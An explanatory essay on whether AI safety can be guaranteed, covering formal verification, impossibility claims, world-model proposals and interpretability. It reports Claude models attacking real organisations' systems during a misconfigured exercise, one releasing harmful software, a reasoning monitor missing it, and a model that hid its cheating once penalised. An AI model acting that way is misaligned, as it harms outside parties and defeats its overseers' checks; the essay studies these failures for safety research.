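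People can also behave correctly while misunderstanding a situation. Sotala describes an acquaintance with little emotional empathy who believed until quite late in life that crying was a deliberate way to get sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, before learning that people who cry are really in pain. Still, the experiments show that a model's ability to define "harm" or "permission" is poor evidence that it will recognise either while working.

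### Claude and the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting and was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

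The models understood their situations differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised that its target was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation and released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

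Anthropic first said these were mainly operational failures, since the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that nothing around them was real. In September, after a fuller investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the investigators asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had not considered that question in 27 per cent of its steps. But in the other 72 per cent, it had described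 what it saw as part of the simulation, so it missed signs of a real system that it was able to recognise.

Its answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. When the investigators paused the record soon after the model chose the plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it released the software, it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time. Clearer evidence had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unmistakable.

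Anthropic diagnosed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. These are a company's findings about its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

A lack of understanding explains some of this behaviour. Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it had permission to attack, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped once it corrected its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain this way. It knew the action would be wrong on the real internet, and it could recognise the evidence that the internet was real, but it didn't connect the two when doing so would have meant giving up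 its plan. Christiano's distinction between motives and competence doesn't easily fit this case, because the model's pursuit of its task seems to have distorted its beliefs.

Some evidence also supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about inspection. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic calls this effect small. It was more concerned by a test of new software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The software caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the software, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated.

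## What people must understand about an AI to guarantee its safety

People who inspect an AI can be misled, just as the software that monitored Mythos 5 was, so a safety guarantee also depends on what people understand about the AI. They can base the guarantee on tests of the AI's behaviour, knowledge of how it works inside, or a mathematical proof. These support very different conclusions about untested cases.

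### Tests, mechanisms and proofs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that engineers have tested one aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system passed every one, the engineers could be fairly confident that it fails in no more than two encounters per million, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. This conclusion applies to real encounters only if they resemble the simulated ones. The engineers learn nothing about kinds of encounter that the simulator never produces.

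Knowing how something works lets people predict how it will behave in conditions they haven't tested. An engineer who knows how a bridge carries its load can predict that it will hold a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it. But the prediction can fail if the engineer's understanding is incomplete. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, knew how much weight it could carry but didn't know that a steady wind could make it twist itself apart.

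A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, whether or not anyone has tried it. It gives no assurance about the others.

Tests are also less reliable when an AI can recognise them, because it might behave better while being tested. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing, and they call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They add that developers increasingly use AI to run their safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

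### Checking a plan that nobody could have made

People might try to avoid these problems by inspecting each plan before the AI carries it out. Items 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argue that this won't work for a powerful AI, because it considers options that people never think of, it acts in a world that people only partly understand, and a useful plan will depend on facts that the AI has discovered and people haven't. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose plan people can fully understand in advance is "much weaker than humans in that domain". He compares us to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner and still can't tell why the air comes out cold.

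This is false as a general claim about strong systems, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Trying each prime number in turn could take 24 divisions. But if someone tells you the answer is 89 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication, however clever or dishonest that person is. Formal proofs can be checked in the same way, so people could trust a valid proof from Yudkowsky's own imaginary theorem prover in a box.

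These checks are easy because a stated rule determines whether the answer is right, and nothing outside the answer matters. Even a perfectly defined problem may not have such an easy check. Proving that a chess engine's opening move wins would require a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, and the full list could be far too long for anyone to read. A plan for acting among rivals who respond to it is more like the chess move than the multiplication.

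People don't need to understand a plan fully to guarantee its safety. A guarantee concerns a stated harm, and people can sometimes rule out that harm without foreseeing everything else. They can also leave the hard part, producing a proof, to the AI. In an approach called proof-carrying code, a program comes with a formal proof that it has a certain property, and a small, simple checker examines the proof. If the AI can't supply a proof, nobody runs the program. The checker will reject some harmless programs, so this approach is a form of abstention.

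Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans whose possible harms nobody can state precisely and whose effects depend on people, markets or living cells. Item 30 also claims that no output people can check would be enough for a pivotal act, and the example of factoring numbers doesn't refute this claim.

### Rice's theorem and a common mistake about it

Some people think that mathematics rules out safety guarantees altogether, and they often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers what a program does, not how its code looks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an example of a property that a procedure can decide,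 which is having at most 100 internal states.

If a safe program is one that never deletes your files, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is safe. Such a procedure could also reveal whether any program M ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs M in isolation and deletes your files only if M finishes, then use the procedure to check whether the new program would ever delete them. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes.

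People can sometimes know whether a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will not delete your files. A procedure can also correctly classify many programs and return "don't know" for the rest, and programmers can choose to write programs it can classify. A team in Australia took this approach with seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 they had proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code did what their specification required, assuming that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The proof took about 20 person-years.

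Sometimes a guarantee requires no understanding of the program. Suppose an unknown program controls an insulin pump, and a limiter on the pump reduces any dose above 10 units to 10. The pump will never give more than 10 units at once, whatever the program does. But the limiter prevents only the harm its designers thought of, so the pump could still give ten doses in an hour, or none to a patient who needs one.

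Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through an ordinary neural network, because the pass always ends after a fixed number of steps. For common kinds of network, a computer can in principle decide whether a precisely stated property holds, but doing so can take too long.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too big for the computers that regulators certify for aircraft. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five kinds of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

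Each network has 300 internal nodes. A node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This rule makes it possible to prove claims about infinitely many inputs by checking a finite number of cases. For example, suppose one node computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, we need to check only two cases. If x is at least 0, the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

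With 300 nodes there could be 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex that avoids most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the property, letting some nodes have impossible values and repairing them one at a time. It splits a node into its two cases only after repeated repairs. Once it had split about a tenth of the nodes, the others often had just one case left. If Reluplex exhausts the possibilities without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range. It may not finish in a reasonable time, because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

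One property was that the networks must never answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and flying almost straight at the drone, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the researchers tried it on, in just under eight hours altogether. It ran out of time on some other properties. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

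Another result shows that the property itself can be wrong. The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. This property failed for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

The proofs covered only the stated ranges, so the one about approaching aircraft does not apply at 1,400 feet. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which could in principle have led to a wrong result. Most importantly, the proofs were only about the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice would prevent collisions, which would require a model of how aircraft move and respond. On a real flight, the sensors would also have to be right.

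The researchers understood flying well enough to state what advice a network should give, and they could read the network's weights. They did not need to know why it gave the advice it did.

Verification has improved a great deal since 2017. A program called α,β-CROWN won the annual competition for verification tools every year from 2021 to 2025. The leading tools can settle nearly all of a standard set of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks in about two minutes each. They can also handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. But for these larger networks, they mostly prove that small changes to one picture will not change its label. Leading language models are far larger, and nobody has a formula that defines most of the harms people fear from them.

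### Two claims of impossibility

Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) claims that only narrow AI can have a permanent safety certificate. In the proof, an AI is a program that may rewrite itself, and a safety property is a set of acceptable ways for a program to respond to its inputs. A fixed rule turns each version of the program into the next, and this rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita then proves, as an application of Rice's theorem, that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged.

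The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about permanent certificates doesn't follow. For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers every question with an even number. Suppose also that the rewriting rule makes a program always answer 1 if it answers 0 to question 0, and otherwise adds 2 to all its answers. This rule meets the paper's conditions, since it turns the program that always answers 0, which is safe, into an unsafe one. But a program that always answers 2 will have later versions that always answer 4, 6, 8 and so on. It never stops changing, and anyone can prove that it will always be safe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no changing program can have a certificate from the fact that no procedure works for every program, which is the usual mistake about Rice's theorem.

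"Narrow" also has an unusual meaning in the paper. A system is narrow once it stops changing what it computes, so an AI that could do every human job would be narrow if its developers froze it. The paper grants that the theorem may not apply if an AI can make only certain permitted changes to itself, though the AI would then lose some capacity to improve. This conclusion is much more modest than the one in the abstract.

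Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any checker that finishes must examine only a limited part of a program's behaviour, so a harmful change can hide in the rest. This is true of a checker that only observes outputs, but Reluplex works from the network's weights, so it can cover infinitely many inputs and still finish. Gumbau Mezquita adds that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. But someone who demands proofs needs only a small proof checker, which can be far simpler than the AI that finds the proofs.

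*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe AI is too rare to find. The paper calls a network robustly safe if no input, even a slightly altered one, leads to a catastrophic output. It claims that the weight settings that make a network robustly safe have measure zero, which means they take up no volume in the space of all possible settings, just as a line takes up no area on a page. If Yao is right, a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being robustly safe.

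A network with one node is a counterexample. It outputs max(0, wx + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, and any output above 1 counts as catastrophic. If w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8. These safe settings fill a square of area 0.16, so they don't have measure zero.

A safe setting can have unsafe settings arbitrarily close to it and still lie in a region that is almost entirely safe, a possibility the proof mistakenly rules out. For example, every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but the fractions have measure zero, so almost all the numbers around it are irrational. And if a network is safe by some margin, every network with settings close enough to its own is also safe.

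Yao's simulation doesn't support the theorem either. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had less than a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. That standard is looser than robust safety, but the result shows that such policies are rare, not that they have measure zero.

Even if safe networks did have measure zero, they might still be easy to build. The rule "multiply by exactly 2" has measure zero among all rules of the form "multiply by w", yet anyone can write it down. Training can also approach it. If each step halves the distance between w and 2, twenty steps reduce the error to about a millionth of its original size. Yao also notes that if only one function were safe, it would be a tiny fraction of all possible functions. By the same reasoning, calculators would be nearly impossible to build, since only one function is addition.

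The paper's claim that verifying safety is computationally hard in the worst case is better supported, since it agrees with what Katz and colleagues proved. Yao adds that the worst case matters because a powerful AI will look for unusual situations to exploit. But a proof already covers every input in its range, including the most unusual ones. The hardness result concerns networks that are difficult to verify, which developers can choose not to use.

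Yao also makes an informal argument, which is stronger. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, so they may be unable to write down all the rules for safety. That doesn't always follow. Nobody can write down how to play chess brilliantly, but the rule against illegal moves is short. No such rule is available for "don't manipulate anyone", though.

### Trusting a successor

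An AI that requires proofs would face its own problem when it builds another AI. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. Before it can approve a successor that will follow the same rule in situations the first AI can't foresee, it has to prove in T that any action T proves safe is in fact safe. Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only if T can prove the statement itself. If T could prove the general principle, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including opening a dam above a town. A theory that proves only true statements can't do that, so it can't prove the principle.

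The first AI could approve a successor that relied on a weaker theory, if T could prove that theory sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. The first AI could also approve a particular successor for a more specific reason, such as a proof that a limiter like the insulin pump's restricts whatever the successor does. The obstacle only prevents blanket endorsement by an agent that insists on proof.

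People routinely trust their own future reasoning without proving it sound. In 2016, researchers at MIRI described a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later probabilities. It needs far too much computing power to be practical, but it shows that a precisely defined reasoner can trust itself in this weaker sense. Willard's self-justifying theories can prove their own consistency, but that wouldn't be enough here, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about dams.

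### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a general way to build AI with safety guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show only that the chance of a violation is below some figure.

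For drones, the world model would describe how aircraft move, and the specification might be that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. This would supply what the ACAS Xu proofs left out. The AI could be an opaque network, since the proof only has to show that its actions are acceptable.

The main objection is that the world model and the specification are harder to get right than the verifier. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that no model of the physical world is complete enough to give strong guarantees about complex systems, and that people often can't measure the starting conditions well enough to use the models they have. To prove that a new drug will harm nobody, one would need a model of every human body that might receive it. The specification is just as difficult, since people disagree about what counts as harm. An error in either the model or the specification can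 make the proof useless. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model is wrong about something important. The proof can then support only the claim that the chance of a disaster is below about one in a hundred.

Proponents reply that a world model only has to cover what matters for a stated harm, and that it can be cautious, for example by allowing for any wind up to a certain speed instead of predicting the wind. Engineers already do this for bridges and nuclear reactors. AI systems could help write the models in a form that people can read and criticise, and the work can begin in areas such as electricity grids, where the physics is well understood. This is a good reply for those areas, but it is much less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, because nobody has a cautious model of how people respond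 to advice that would still let the AI say anything useful.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme of this kind, called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In late 2025, the agency dropped a plan to fund a new organisation for the programme's machine-learning work and put more emphasis on mathematical tools. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

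### Scientist AI

Bengio's "Scientist AI" would produce probabilities instead of proofs. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Before another AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause a given harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high.

Averaging the theories' risk estimates makes the Scientist AI more cautious than relying on the best single theory would. Suppose one theory has a 90 per cent chance of being right and implies a 0.1 per cent risk of harm, while the alternative has a 10 per cent chance and implies a 50 per cent risk. Under a 1 per cent limit, relying on the best theory would allow the action. The average risk, weighted by each theory's chance of being right, is about 5 per cent, so the Scientist AI would block it. Like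 the bar owner who predicts fights only when all the remaining possibilities agree, the Scientist AI takes account of theories it can't yet rule out.

It has the same weakness, because its estimate may be badly wrong if it never considers the true theory or gives that theory almost no weight. Somebody also has to define harm. Proponents suggest that people could describe a harm in ordinary language and have the system average over different interpretations. This would make the specification easier to write but harder to check. They also argue that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the ideal answer, while the same increase makes an agent better at exploiting flaws in its goal. That is plausible if training produces a system that only predicts, which would need separate evidence.

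Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. Nobody has yet shown that a large model can give reliable probabilities of harm in situations unlike those it learned from.

### What interpretability can support

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have fully explained some very small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It represented the numbers as rotations and combined them using rules from trigonometry. Someone who knows this method can say much more about how the network will handle untested sums than someone who has only seen its correct answers.

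Explanations like this can also lead to proofs. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues studied small networks that picked the largest number from a short list, and used what they learned to prove that the networks had at least a certain accuracy. The better they understood a network, the shorter they could make the proof. But the small effects they couldn't explain added up, which made it hard to prove much about how well the networks performed, and a large model has far more of these effects.

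Researchers can partly explain how large models produce some answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other finding its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, so they could not have relied on that answer instead of examining its internal computation. They also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

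That may be enough to find a problem, but not to show that there is none. In another Anthropic experiment, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included interpretability and searching the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. But the successful teams knew there was something to look for. A team that finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search missed something. Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect the field to detect deceptive AI reliably, though he still thought it useful alongside other methods.

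*AGI Ruin* also points out that if developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector for bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI's researchers found something similar in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers can avoid this problem by using the detector only as a check and not in training. But, as the paper also notes, if the check shows that a model is planning something terrible, they still have to work out how to build one that isn't.
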